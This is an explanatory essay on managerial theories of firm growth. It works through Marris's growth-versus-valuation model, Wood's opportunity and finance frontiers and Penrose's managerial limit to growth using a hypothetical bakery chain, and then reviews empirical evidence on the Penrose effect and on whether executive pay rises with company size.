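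Some diversification raises the profit rate. Cleasby explains that a firm that has not been growing usually has a few good opportunities, and that growth can invigorate its managers. Beyond some point, faster diversification lowers the profit rate. Managers have limited attention, an idea Marris took from Penrose, so more of the new products fail when the firm launches them faster. If the firm copies products that others already sell, the existing producers fight back. The firm also has to spend more on advertising and research, and keep its prices low.

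A graph of the profit rate against the growth rate rises at first and then falls. Marris called this the demand curve, although it has little to do with the ordinary demand curve, which relates price to quantity.

### Paying for capacity

In the strictest version of the older theory, finance does not limit growth. A firm whose return exceeds the market's required rate can raise unlimited capital, and any other firm can raise none. Marris (1964), in *'Supply'*, called this "hopelessly unrealistic." In his view, every institution has to offer investors a higher return to raise more money from them in a given period.

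Managers could stretch the firm's finances in several ways, but Cleasby describes how each puts their jobs at risk. Heavy debt or too little cash can make the firm insolvent. Too much idle cash attracts buyers who think they can use it better. If managers retain most of the profit and then earn little on it, the share price falls, which also attracts buyers.

Managers therefore choose the most debt and the least cash they consider safe. The growth of capital then depends on how much profit the firm makes and how much of it the managers retain. If we ignore debt, this relationship is the growth identity again, g = r × p. On the graph, it is a straight line from the origin that becomes flatter as managers retain more, because a given profit rate then finances faster growth.

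### Where the two sides balance

Growth is sustainable only where demand and capital grow at the same rate. Marris (1998), in *The Completed Micro Model*, described this as balancing the "profitable growth of demand" with the growth of capacity that the firm can finance. (The original chapter had the title "Complete Micro Models". Marris later admitted that the plural was a mistake, because there was basically only one model.)

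Suppose the bakery chain has $100 million of capital, and that its profit rate depends on its growth rate as follows, with both written as decimals:

p = 0.15 − 7.8125g²

The numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the low growth rates at which faster growth raises profit. A chain that doesn't grow earns 15% on its capital. At 5% growth it earns about 13%, and at 7% it earns 11.2%.

If the managers now retain half the profit and demand grows by 5% a year, they retain about $6.5 million but need only $5 million for new shops, so unused cash piles up. If demand grows by 7%, they retain about $5.6 million but need $7 million. Retained profit equals the cost of new shops at a growth rate of about 6.1%.

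The managers can move the balance to a higher growth rate by retaining more of the profit. If they retained all of it, growth would rise and the profit rate would fall until both were about 8.9%. The chain cannot sustain faster growth than that without outside money.

### What growth does to the firm's value

If the firm retained all its profits, shareholders would receive no dividends, so the next step is to work out how each growth rate affects the value of their shares. Wood (2025), in *A Theory of Profits fifty years on*, credits the dividend-based version of this calculation to the Cambridge economist Richard Kahn and notes that Marris adopted it in 1998.

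A firm with capital K earns p × K in a year, puts g × K back into the business and can pay out the difference, (p − g) × K. As in Damodaran's example, the firm's value is this payout divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. Dividing by K gives the valuation ratio:

v = (p − g) / (i − g)

The formula works only if g stays below i, since otherwise the payouts grow faster than investors discount them. Cleasby's version has an extra factor of (1 + i) because the first dividend arrives immediately, but this doesn't change which growth rate is best for shareholders.

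Growth affects v in two ways. It reduces the first dividend, because the firm earns a lower profit rate and reinvests more, but it makes later dividends grow faster. If investors require 10%, the chain's figures are:

| Growth rate | Profit rate | Share of profit retained | Valuation ratio | Market value ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 1.50 | 150 |
| 2% | 14.7% | 14% | 1.59 | 159 |
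| 4% | 13.8% | 29% | 1.625 | 162.5 |
| 5% | 13.0% | 38% | 1.61 | 161 |
| 6% | 12.2% | 49% | 1.55 | 155 |
| 7% | 11.2% | 63% | 1.39 | 139 |
| 8% | 10.0% | 80% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 8.9% | 8.9% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The profit rate is highest at zero growth, but the firm's value peaks at 4% growth. A value maximizer would therefore also choose to grow, and Marris's firm differs from it only in how fast it grows.

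(The zero in the last row is an extreme result of assuming that the policy lasts forever. In practice investors would pay something for the chain, in the hope that someone would eventually change the policy.)

The chain's value changes little near its peak. Growing at 5% instead of 4% costs shareholders about 1% of that value, and growing at 6% costs them about 5%. After 20 years, the chain that grows at 6% has 46% more capital than the one that grows at 4%. Managers who care about size can therefore make the chain much larger before shareholders lose much. The last increases in growth cost shareholders far more, with the move from 7% to 8% eliminating more than a quarter of the chain's remaining value.

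Any smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak, as the profit curve was in Baumol's model. How far the flat part extends depends on the numbers, and managers would have less room at a chain whose profit rate fell more abruptly with growth. Even a 5% loss is almost $8 million for these shareholders.

Neither a valuation ratio above 1 nor a high average profit rate shows that managers are serving shareholders. At 7% growth, the chain is worth $39 million more than the capital in it, but its managers have given up $23 million of value.

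### How the takeover threat sets the limit

A low valuation ratio gives others a reason to buy the firm. According to Marris, as quoted by Cleasby, each potential buyer, or "raider", assigns the firm a valuation ratio based on the policy the buyer would follow after taking over. A raid becomes likely when the highest of these ratios exceeds the market's.

Suppose a raider could run the chain as well as its managers do but would choose 4% growth, which would make the chain worth $162.5 million. If the managers are growing it at 7%, the raider could buy the shares for about $139 million and gain about $23.4 million, less the cost of the takeover. That cost includes the premium needed to persuade shareholders to sell, the expense of raising the money and the reorganization afterwards. If it comes to $23.4 million or more, the managers are safe from this takeover at 7% growth.

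If a stronger takeover market cuts the cost of a takeover by two thirds, to $7.8 million, the managers have to keep v at about 1.55 or higher, so they slow growth by only one percentage point, to 6%. At a cost of $1.6 million, they slow it to 5%. As the cost falls, almost all of the shareholders' loss disappears well before the managers' preference for growth does.

Nobody knows exactly where the limit is. Cleasby notes that it also depends on the raider's patience and efficiency. A raider that could raise the profit rate by one percentage point at every growth rate could make the chain worth about $181 million. That might put even managers who maximized value at risk of a takeover, so a takeover is weak evidence that the old managers were growing the firm too fast.

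Managers may also prefer slightly slower growth that leaves them a margin of safety against takeover. In one version of Marris's model, they trade growth against security instead of growing up to a fixed limit. Wood quotes Marris as later calling this version "obviously superior" but "rather inconvenient for qualitative analysis". In either version, a stronger takeover threat makes managers choose slower growth and a higher valuation ratio.

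Cleasby noticed that strong evidence for Marris's account of takeovers could support the theory that firms maximize value, which Marris's own theory was supposed to replace. If takeovers were cheap and raiders quick, managers would have to run the firm almost exactly as its owners wished. I think the model survives this because it leaves the cost of a takeover to be measured, and value maximization is the special case where that cost is close to zero. But the model predicts little until someone has measured the cost.

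The discount rate causes a worse problem for anyone trying to detect a growth preference from outside. The chain's value would peak at about 7% growth if its investors required a 9% return instead of 10%, and at about 2.6% growth if they required 11%. Managers who grow the chain at 7% therefore give up a seventh of its value if investors require 10%, but almost none if they require 9%. Economists rarely know a company's required return to within a percentage point.

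### What steady growth leaves out

The model assumes that a given yearly effort to create demand will produce the same growth rate forever. Marris defended this by distinguishing the firm's immediate environment, which it can change, from a constant "super-environment" that determines how fast it can do so. Cleasby calls this an ad hoc adjustment, because a defender of the theory can explain any failed prediction by saying that the super-environment changed.

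Other firms are part of that environment. Cleasby cites criticisms by Adrian Wood in 1971 and by P. J. Devine in 1974, who argued that the cost of finding customers depends on what rivals are doing. Devine thought the assumptions that let any one firm grow steadily therefore logically ruled out steady growth by all firms. Ten bakery chains that share a market growing at 3% a year cannot all grow at 7% by selling bread. They might manage it for a while by moving into other markets, but then they would compete with the firms already there.

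The objection is stronger for the economy as a whole than for a single firm over a few years. Even then, the model requires a diversifying firm to need the same capital per dollar of sales in every new business, which is unlikely.

The assumption of steady growth also rules out a life cycle. McNutt describes how Dennis Mueller changed the model in the 1970s to allow for one. While a firm is young and its markets are expanding, fast growth can suit both managers and shareholders. As the markets mature, profits become more modest, and managers who prefer growth retain an increasing share of them. Growth slows but remains faster than shareholders would choose. The conflict between managers and shareholders therefore develops as the firm ages, rather than staying the same size every year as it does in the steady-growth model.

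The model gives each firm a single curve relating growth to profit, but firms differ in skill. A badly run chain might earn 11% while growing at 7% because its managers waste money, and an outsider could think they had chosen to give up profit for growth. Cleasby thought it impossible in practice to tell from a firm's accounts whether waste or a preference for growth was the right explanation.

### Wood's two frontiers

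Marris had taught Wood at Cambridge, and Wood's 1975 book *A Theory of Profits* used a similar diagram to explain instead what share of national income goes to profits. He therefore measured profit as a margin, the percentage of sales revenue that a firm keeps as profit, and measured growth by sales.

The opportunity frontier shows the highest margin that a firm can earn at each growth rate. It slopes down because lower prices, better products and marketing attract customers but reduce the margin. The finance frontier shows the lowest margin that will pay for each growth rate. It slopes up because faster growth needs more investment. A growth-maximizing firm chooses the growth rate at which the two frontiers cross.

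The position of the finance frontier depends on how much investment each additional dollar of sales requires, how much profit the firm can retain, how much outside money it can raise, and how much cash it wants to hold in reserve. If each additional dollar of yearly sales requires a dollar of investment, and the firm can retain half its profit but cannot raise outside money, then 8% growth requires a profit margin of 16%.

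Marris and his student Wood moved in opposite directions on finance. Modigliani and Miller, along with Kahn, convinced Marris that retention and borrowing were irrelevant to a firm's choice of margin and growth. Wood had thought Modigliani and Miller partly right but came to think them "almost entirely wrong". One reason was that his inherited portfolio lost about two thirds of its value between 1972 and 1974, while he was selling shares to pay for home improvements. Marris later described Wood's book as "misguided", though the two remained friends.

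### What changes when shareholders take control

In 1975 Wood accepted, with little discussion, Marris's view that companies typically aim for growth. By 2025 he no longer thought this was true of companies in general, because hostile takeovers and pay linked to share prices had given shareholders more influence. Following Thomas Dallery's analysis, Wood distinguishes two possible effects.

If shareholders become stronger while managers still aim for growth, the shareholders demand higher dividends and fewer new shares, so less of each year's profit is available for investment. The finance frontier moves up, and the firm raises its margin and grows more slowly. Wood adds that financial innovation has made outside money easier to get, which could more than cancel this effect for some firms.

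If shareholders take control, they choose the point on the opportunity frontier that they like best, and growth has no special claim. Wood assumes that they maximize the present value of all future profits, and that growth falls with the square of the margin:

g = α − β × margin²

Here α is how fast the firm would grow if it made no profit, and β is how much growth it loses by raising its margin. A firm with strong market power has a low β, because few customers leave when it raises its prices. Maximizing the value of profits then gives:

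preferred margin = √((i − α) / β)

preferred growth = 2α − i

For example, let α be 9% and i be 10%, so shareholders prefer 8% growth whatever the firm's market power. Taxes, interest and dividends take half the profit, and each additional dollar of sales needs a dollar of investment, as before. The table compares a firm in a crowded market (β = 0.64) with one that has strong market power (β = 0.16).

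| | Crowded market | Strong market power |
|---|---|---|
| Growth maximizer | 15.1% margin, 7.5% growth | 17.1% margin, 8.5% growth |
| Shareholders' preference | 12.5% margin, 8% growth | 25% margin, 8% growth |
| Shareholder-run firm, in fact | 15.1% margin, 7.5% growth | 25% margin, 8% growth |

Shareholder control makes a large difference when the firm has strong market power. The firm raises its margin from 17.1% to 25%, grows a little more slowly, and can pay out the money it doesn't need for investment.

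In the crowded market, a firm run for its shareholders ends up with the same margin and growth rate as one that maximizes growth. The shareholders would prefer a 12.5% margin and 8% growth, but 8% growth requires a 16% margin. They have to raise prices, which brings in more profit and slows growth, until the firm can pay for the growth that remains. This happens where the two frontiers cross.

Wood expects this in firms with high growth potential and little market power, because they need a lot of investment and competition keeps them from earning enough to pay for it. Even a firm with a strong market position can run short of money if its opportunities are exceptional.

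The table also shows why competition might affect margins less than standard theory predicts. Moving from strong market power to a crowded market halves the margin that shareholders prefer, but lowers the growth maximizer's margin by only two percentage points, because the firm still has to pay for its investment. Jordan Melmiès has found that competition has surprisingly little influence on profitability. Wood considers this the only clearly focused test of the 1975 theory, though an indirect one.

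### How far the resemblance goes

Wood's formula exaggerates how much growth shareholders want because it values all future profits, including the part the firm has to reinvest, with shareholders deciding on dividends afterwards. Kahn's formula values only the dividends.

If the bakery chain's shareholders valued all profits, they would want it to grow faster at every rate up to the 8.9% at which it retains all of them. They would then value the chain at almost eight times its capital, although it would never pay them a dividend. Under Kahn's formula, the same policy is worth nothing to them.

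More generally, steady growth is hard to reconcile with a permanent shortage of finance. A firm worth running earns at least the return its owners require, and in these models it cannot grow faster than that return forever. Its profit after tax and interest can therefore always pay for its growth if the owners forgo enough dividends. A permanent shortage must have another cause, such as owners who insist on dividends or a growing need for cash reserves.

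The resemblance between growth-maximizing and value-maximizing firms makes more sense if it is temporary. Suppose a young bakery has $10 million of capital and makes $1.5 million a year. It finds excellent sites that would cost $5 million and earn 25%, but other chains will take them within the year, and no bank or investor will provide the money. Its managers would pay no dividend and open as many shops as they could, whether they wanted to maximize value or wanted growth for its own sake. An outsider couldn't tell from that year's accounts which goal they had.

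Value maximizers and growth maximizers would behave alike until the good sites were gone. Then the value maximizers would start paying dividends, while the growth maximizers would look for somewhere else to expand.

The difference might show up sooner in how much firms borrow. Wood argues that shareholders who own many companies fear the bankruptcy of any one of them less than its managers do, so a shareholder-run firm that is short of money will borrow more to get closer to the growth its owners want. Under his simplifying assumptions, such a firm grows faster than one whose managers maximize growth, because those managers are too worried about their jobs to borrow as much.

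## How does management itself limit a firm's growth?

In Marris's model, a firm has to find customers and money to grow. Edith Penrose concluded that even a firm with plenty of both could not grow as fast as it liked, because it would run short of managers who knew the firm.

Pitelis (2009), in *Edith Penrose's 'The Theory of the Growth of the Firm' Fifty Years Later*, quotes Penrose's recollection that she had "no special interest in firms" when she joined a research project on their growth at Johns Hopkins University. After nine months of reading, she decided that the standard theory of the firm was irrelevant to how firms grow. In that theory, a firm grows only by producing more of the same product, and its best size is the output at which average cost is lowest. Penrose also studied the Hercules Powder Company from the inside, and she published *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* in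 1959. Michie and Oughton (2024), in *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*, quote a 1984 lecture in which she complained that the economists' firm had no "insides".

### Why a firm always has a reason to expand

Penrose described a firm as a collection of resources, including its people, under a single administration. The inputs to production are the services these resources provide, and one resource can provide many. A delivery van can carry bread to shops in the morning and cakes to weddings in the afternoon. How many uses a firm finds depends on what its people know, so two firms with the same equipment can have quite different opportunities.

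Some services always go unused, partly because resources come in fixed sizes. Suppose an oven bakes 300 loaves an hour, a slicing machine handles 400 and a van can take away 500. A bakery must produce at least 6,000 loaves an hour, with 20 ovens, 15 slicers and 12 vans, to keep all of its equipment fully busy.

Managers also create spare capacity as they work. Planning and carrying out an expansion takes up much of their time. When they finish, they get that time back, and they have usually become better at their jobs. Part of their skill is knowledge of this particular firm, so their skill is worth more inside the firm than outside. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, quote the thought Penrose attributed to managers with spare resources: "there ought to be some way in which I can use that". Each expansion brings in new resources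 with spare capacity of their own, so the incentive to expand doesn't disappear at any particular size.

### Why the limit falls on the rate of growth

Management limits a firm's growth because the firm can't hire new managers who already know how it works. Tan and Mahoney (2007) explain Penrose's reasoning in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*. Experienced managers have to know about and approve the firm's plans, even when they leave the details to others. They work as a team, and much of what they know is too complicated to write down as instructions. New managers learn it by working alongside experienced ones, who then have less time to run the firm and plan its expansion.

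The existing managers therefore limit how many newcomers the firm can absorb in a given year. If the firm expands faster than that, people who don't yet know the firm or each other make mistakes, and the experienced managers have even less time to train them. The firm loses efficiency and grows more slowly afterwards, which economists call the Penrose effect. (The argument relies on experience passing slowly from person to person, which might not apply to AI managers that a firm could copy.)

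Newcomers eventually gain experience and can train others, so the limit recedes. Penrose concluded that management limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become, and she doubted the common view that a firm eventually becomes too large to manage. The limit on speed leaves room for small firms, because large ones in a growing economy can't expand quickly enough to take every good opportunity.

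### A training bottleneck in numbers

Suppose the bakery chain has 400 shops and 100 experienced managers. One manager can run five shops, so 80 of them run the existing shops and the other 20 have time for expansion. Opening a shop takes 0.4 of a manager's year. Training a newcomer also takes 0.4 of an experienced manager's year, and the newcomer contributes nothing until the year is over.

Opening 40 shops takes up 16 of the 20 free managers, and the other four can train 10 newcomers. The next year, the chain has 440 shops and 110 experienced managers. Of these, 22 are free, so the chain can open 44 shops and train 11 newcomers. As far as management is concerned, it can keep growing by 10% a year however large it gets.

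The chain could try to grow faster by skipping the training and using all 20 free managers to open 50 shops. It would then have 450 shops to run with the same 100 managers, only ten of whom would be free. If it resumed training one newcomer for every four new shops, it could open only 20 shops in the second year.

The chain could also train 20 newcomers in the first year, which would leave time to open only 30 shops. But in the second year it would have 34 free managers and could open 68.

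| First-year policy | Newcomers trained | Shops after one year | Shops after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10 | 440 | 484 |
| Rush | 0 | 450 | 470 |
| Train first | 20 | 430 | 498 |

Even managers who care only about size have a reason not to rush if they expect to still be at the firm in two years. To speed up growth, they have to expand management faster than the business for a while. They can't do this without limit either, because training 50 newcomers would occupy all 20 free managers and leave nobody to open shops.

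### Profit as the reason for growth

Marris reviewed Penrose's book in 1961 and predicted that it would be one of the most influential of the decade. In his own theory, however, managers are willing to give up some of the firm's value for faster growth, while Penrose assumed that firms want to increase their total long-run profit, partly, as Pitelis quotes her, "in order to make more profit through expansion".

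Penrose's aim, taken literally, can lead to the same decisions as a preference for growth. A manager with either aim would favour opening the bakery chain's badly located shops, which add to its total profit even though they reduce the owners' wealth. A value maximizer would pay the money out to the owners instead.

Michie and Oughton note, however, that Penrose expected managers' objectives to differ from one person to the next. Her limit on growth applies whatever the objective. A value-maximizing firm with excellent opportunities would still have to train managers before it could pursue all of those opportunities.

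### Growth that costs more the faster it goes

The economist Hirofumi Uzawa built the idea into a mathematical model of a whole economy in *Time Preference and the Penrose Effect in a Two-Class Model of Economic Growth* (1969). A later paper, Uzawa (2002), *Intergenerational Equity and Dynamic Duality Principles*, restates the central formula:

yearly increase in capital = φ(A, k)

Here A is the amount invested, k is the existing capital, and φ is what Uzawa calls the Penrose function. More investment always produces more capital, but each additional dollar produces less than the one before. Economists call this loss an adjustment cost.

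The bakery chain's profit formula from the Marris model, p = 0.15 − 7.8125g², behaves this way if we assume strain on management causes the whole fall in profit. To grow by 4%, the chain spends $4 million on shops and loses $1.25 million of profit, a total of $5.25 million. To grow by 8%, it spends $8 million and loses $5 million, a total of $13 million. The first $4 million of new capital therefore costs $5.25 million, and the second costs $7.75 million.

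This version leaves out the part of Penrose's argument about time. In it, the cost of growing this year doesn't depend on how many managers the firm trained last year. A firm that faced only this cost would spread its growth evenly. The chain would lose $5 million of profit if it grew by 8% one year and not at all the next, but just over $2.5 million if it grew by 4% in both years. Fast growth in one year would then usually be followed by fast growth in the next, whereas most tests of the Penrose effect look for slower growth after a year of fast growth.

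### Does fast growth make later growth slower?

Lockett and colleagues tested this using official records of 6,433 Swedish firms that grew between 1987 and 1996 and had at least 20 employees at the end of that period. They measured size by employment and separated internal growth from the jobs that came with acquired workplaces. In the 13,335 cases where a firm grew internally in a given year, an additional 10 percentage points of internal growth the year before went with about 7 points less growth that year. The association was almost the same for internal growth two or three years earlier.

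That is a large effect, but it is estimated only from years in which firms grew, which leaves out the stagnation that Penrose expected to follow a rush. Across all 28,173 yearly observations, the estimate was nearly as large but too imprecise to rule out zero. The effect was also about as strong after three years as after one. If training were the whole problem, it should have faded as newcomers gained experience.

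Chance can also make fast growers slow down. Suppose 100 chains have identical prospects, and each year a random half grow by 10% while the others don't grow. The 50 that grew by 10% this year will grow by only 5% on average next year, although nothing is wrong with their management. Temporary changes in employment can exaggerate the pattern. A firm with 1,000 permanent staff that happens to have 100 seasonal workers on the day of the count will seem to grow by 10% and then shrink by 9%. Lockett and colleagues used statistical methods meant to reduce such distortions, but these methods don't correct for leaving out the years without growth.

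Saturated demand is another possible cause. A bakery chain opens its first shops in the best locations, so later ones attract fewer customers even if its managers are excellent. Penrose assumed that firms could always find new opportunities, an assumption that Lockett and colleagues think suited American manufacturers in the 1950s better than firms today. They argue that the strain on management alone cannot explain the Swedish slowdown, and that firms also used up the opportunities closest to their existing business. They cite the economist Paul Geroski, who doubted that adjustment costs had much visible effect on growth.

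### Do firms with more managers to spare keep growing?

A more revealing test is whether growth slows less in firms with more management to spare, since luck and saturated markets would not obviously favour those firms. Tan and Mahoney studied 118 investments that 92 Japanese companies made in American manufacturing industries. For each, they compared employment growth between the first and fourth years with employment growth between the fourth and seventh.

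Employment grew by 186% on average in the first period and by 47% in the second, which is unsurprising for operations that started small. But the operations that grew fastest in the first period did not grow more slowly than the others in the second. The correlation between the two growth rates was slightly positive, at 0.17.

Early growth was more likely to continue where expatriates sent by the parent company made up a larger share of the staff. This fits Penrose's theory, because expatriates already knew the company and could train local managers. But the estimates imply that in an operation with no expatriates, an extra 100 percentage points of early growth reduced later growth by only about 3 points. Where expatriates made up a quarter of the staff, the same early growth went with about 14 points more later growth. The evidence for this difference weakened when Tan and Mahoney tested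 all their explanations together.

Growth was less likely to continue in American industries where sales were unpredictable, perhaps because managers there found it harder to learn from experience. An earlier paper, Tan and Mahoney (2005), *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, found that fast growth did reduce the later growth of Japanese firms in American industries that were highly unionized or global, or that relied on knowledge that is hard to write down. The Penrose effect therefore seems to depend on how hard it is to train managers in a particular business.

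Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte (2012), in *Managerial services and complexity in a firm's expansion process*, followed the management boards of 91 large German companies between 1985 and 2007, and measured expansion by the number of new subsidiaries relative to existing ones. Their estimates imply that doubling the size of the board over three years went with about 19% faster expansion in the next three, so a typical company would add about 21 subsidiaries for every 100 it already had, instead of 17. An additional year of shared experience on the board went with 8.5% faster expansion.

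These companies expanded about 7% more slowly in the three years after entering one completely unrelated industry, and they also expanded more slowly after entering culturally distant countries. After allowing for how unfamiliar the new industries and countries were, Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte found no clear effect from the number of earlier expansions. Their results support Penrose's view that managers find it easier to expand in markets they already know. The evidence on board size is weaker, because a company planning to expand may appoint more board members beforehand.

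A team's mix of backgrounds may also matter. In *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?*, Chen, Kang and Butler (2018) studied listed manufacturers in Taiwan and found that the Penrose effect was more likely where top managers had similar education, professional backgrounds and lengths of service on the team.

Gander (2010), in *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, used American occupational statistics for 2003 to 2006 to compare the growth of managerial resources with the growth of firm size. Managerial resources grew faster, which is what Penrose's theory predicts on Gander's reading. The bakery chain would show the same pattern if it trained managers first so that it could grow faster. But management could also outgrow the rest of a firm because larger firms are harder to coordinate, or because managers like having more subordinates.

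### Ways round the limit

A firm can grow faster than it trains managers if someone else supplies them. In franchising, independent owners run shops under the chain's name and do much of the managing. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies from the 1990s in which American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own outlets.

Acquisitions bring in whole teams of managers who already know the business they run. Penrose thought a firm could use acquisitions to get the knowledge it needed to enter a new field. But the buyer's managers then have to combine the two organizations, which leaves them less time for internal growth, so she expected management to limit this kind of expansion too.

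Lockett and colleagues found no such trade-off in Sweden. Among growing firms, an acquisition that added 10% to employment was associated with about 9.5 percentage points more internal growth in the same year, and 7 to 9 points more in each of the next three years. They concluded that Penrose had overestimated the difficulty of absorbing acquisitions, and that acquired firms bring new resources and knowledge that create further opportunities.

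Across all the observations, only the same-year effect was clear, and it has other possible explanations. A firm with good prospects may buy companies and hire staff at the same time. It may also move employees from an acquired workplace to one it already owned, where they would count as internal growth.

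## Do managers gain more from size than from profit?

Baumol and Marris both assumed that managers who run a larger company earn more. Economists have tested this on pay data since the 1950s, and nearly all find that large companies pay their executives more. That alone doesn't mean a manager can get a raise by making a company larger.

### What the early studies measured

*An Examination of the Determinants of Executive Compensation Levels in Large Manufacturing* (Tharp, 1977) reviews the first results, which contradicted each other. In 1951, the consultant Arch Patton concluded from data on 411 companies that profit was by far the most important influence on executive pay. David Roberts used the same sources in 1956 and concluded that only size mattered.

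Comparing companies did not show Roberts whether managers' pay followed sales or profit, because the two were too closely correlated (0.91 in a subsample of 77 companies). Roberts then looked at changes between 1935 and 1950, and found that pay followed sales more closely than profit. McGuire, Chiu and Elbing reached a similar conclusion in 1962 from data on 45 large industrial companies.

Wilbur Lewellen and Blaine Huntsman found the opposite in 1970. They studied 50 large companies at three-year intervals from 1942 to 1963 and jointly estimated the effects of profit and sales on pay. They divided every figure by the company's assets so that the largest companies would not dominate the estimates. Higher profit went with higher pay in every year they examined, while sales had no clear effect in any. Replacing profit with the market value of the company's shares made little difference.

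This is evidence against Baumol's claim about sales, but not against the idea that managers are rewarded for size. Lewellen and Huntsman tested the effect of total profit in dollars, which a company can increase by making poor investments. The bakery chain's badly located shops, for example, add to its total profit at its owners' expense. Spending $10 million on the shops instead of paying it out as dividends leaves the chain's market value $6 million higher. A manager whose pay rises with total profit or total market value therefore gains from opening them. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck similarly criticize traditional bonus plans for leading managers to ignore the cost of capital.

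Tharp's own data covered 80 of the largest American manufacturers from 1961 to 1975. Executives' salary levels were associated with company size, but changes in salary were associated with profitability. Bonuses changed with both size and profitability, while the value of new stock options depended only on the change in size. One pay package could therefore reward both profit and growth.

*How Much Does Performance Matter?* (Tosi, Werner and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of many studies and found that size accounted for more than 40% of the variation in chief executives' total pay, and performance for less than 5%. Size can account for more of the variation without offering any one manager more to gain, because companies differ much more in size than in profit rate. One large company can be a hundred times the size of another, but its profit rate is rarely even five times as high.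 The paper also found that changes in pay were about as sensitive to changes in performance as to changes in size.

### Why large companies pay more

Economists usually describe the relationship by its elasticity, the percentage by which pay rises when size rises by 1%. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), give one third as a typical estimate:

pay ∝ size^(1/3)

Chief executive pay tends to rise with the cube root of a company's value, so a company twice as large pays about 26% more. If a company worth $1 billion pays its chief executive $2 million, a company worth $10 billion would pay about 2.15 times as much, or $4.3 million.

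Gabaix and Landier explain this pattern without assuming that companies reward managers for growth. Suppose one candidate for chief executive would raise a company's value by 0.1% more than another. That difference is worth $10 million to a $10 billion company but only $100,000 to a $100 million company. The larger company will outbid the smaller one, so the best managers end up at the largest companies and earn the most.

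Very small differences in talent can produce large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the top one earns over 500% more. In their model, a chief executive would gain nothing by buying other companies, because pay depends on the market's view of the manager's talent, and acquisitions don't make a manager more talented.

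The model also implies that pay depends on the size of everyone else's company. With Gabaix and Landier's preferred numbers, the formula is:

pay = D × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of own company)^(1/3)

Here D is a constant that reflects how much talent matters. Under the formula, pay at a company rises by about 80% if only that company grows sixfold, but if every company does, they all bid more for the same managers and pay rises sixfold. Between 1980 and 2003, large American companies and their chief executives' pay both grew about sixfold. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that top pay also closely followed average company value from 2004 to 2011.

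The model fits earlier decades badly. In *Executive Compensation*, Frydman and Saks (2010) collected the pay of top executives at 101 large American companies between 1936 and 2005. Median pay, adjusted for inflation, barely changed from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, although companies grew considerably. Frydman and Saks warn that pay and company size could have matched closely after that only because both happened to be rising.

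Baumol and Marris wrote in these same decades. Executives as a group got little extra pay as American companies grew, though managers of larger companies could still earn more than managers of smaller ones.

Other evidence suggests that talent is not the whole explanation for high pay. *Performance for pay?* compares chief executives' pay after adjusting for industry and company size. Shares in the tenth of companies that paid the most on this measure returned about 9% less than expected over the next three years. If those companies were paying for better managers, investors had overestimated how much they would gain from those managers.

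### Does expansion raise a manager's pay?

A better test follows managers who expand their companies. One of Gabaix and Landier's estimates tracks the same companies over time. Among the 1,000 largest, a 10% increase in market value went with about 2.6% more pay. But market value can rise because a manager performs well, because the company hires a better manager, or because it retains money and expands.

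Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, tried to isolate the effect of expansion on pay by controlling for performance and company characteristics. They found that chief executives who had decided to enlarge their companies earned more afterwards. The difference was economically meaningful and persisted when the sample excluded companies that had made large acquisitions. This fits the managerial theories better than the pure matching model, but it could also mean that boards gave able managers both more money to invest and higher pay.

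Acquisitions make the effect of growth easier to see because they enlarge a company suddenly and investors react at once. Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, studied acquisitions from the 1990s. Even when the buyer's shareholders lost money, its chief executive was better off financially three quarters of the time. According to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007), this happened because boards granted chief executives new shares and options after the deal, worth more than their old ones had lost.

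Companies with stronger boards still cut their chief executives' pay for poor results after a merger. Harford and Li found that chief executives got no such reward for major capital spending, such as building new plants. A manager of the bakery chain might therefore gain from buying a rival with 50 shops but not from building 50 new ones. Harford and Li's result seems to conflict with Bebchuk and Grinstein's finding that chief executives were paid more for expansion even without large acquisitions.

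The pay reward for acquisitions seems to have shrunk after 2005. In *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, Bargeron and Denis (2021) examined American deals worth at least 5% of the buyer's market value. From 1993 to 2005, chief executives who completed such a deal got raises about 8 percentage points larger than those of other chief executives that year. From 2006 to 2018, the difference was about 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

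Only deals that the buyer paid for entirely in its own shares brought a clear increase in the chief executive's pay, and these fell from 23% of deals in the first period to 6% in the second. Bargeron and Denis think that boards gave the extra pay, mostly in shares and options, to reassure the target's owners that the buyer's shares weren't overpriced, since a chief executive who accepts more shares has less reason to use overpriced ones to buy a company. They would have expected larger increases where boards were weak if managers were using acquisitions to enrich themselves, but they found no sign of this.

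However, the later figures are still consistent with a modest reward for size. At an elasticity of one third, an acquisition that made a company 8% more valuable would raise pay by only 2.6%, about the same as the estimate that Bargeron and Denis could not distinguish from zero. Their results are stronger evidence against a special bonus for deals than against ordinary pay growth in a larger company.

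### What happens when managers own shares

Salary is only part of what managers stand to gain or lose. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that American chief executives gained or lost only $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, including the effects of the executives' own shares and options and the risk of dismissal.

Suppose the bakery chain's chief executive earns $500,000 a year at 4% growth, the rate that maximizes the chain's value, and that pay rises with market value at an elasticity of one third. Choosing 6% growth instead would immediately cut the chain's value by almost $8 million and the chief executive's pay to about $492,000. But within three years the chain would be worth more than if it had grown at 4%. After 20 years, the chief executive would earn about $725,000, compared with $649,000 at 4% growth.

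At a 10% discount rate, the extra pay over those 20 years is worth about $164,000 today. A chief executive with the exposure that Jensen and Murphy estimated would lose only about $25,000 from the fall in the chain's value, so faster growth would still pay. It would stop paying for a chief executive who owned more than about 2.1% of the shares. (If pay depended only on talent, as Gabaix and Landier believe, there would be no extra pay and even a small shareholding would favour 4% growth.)

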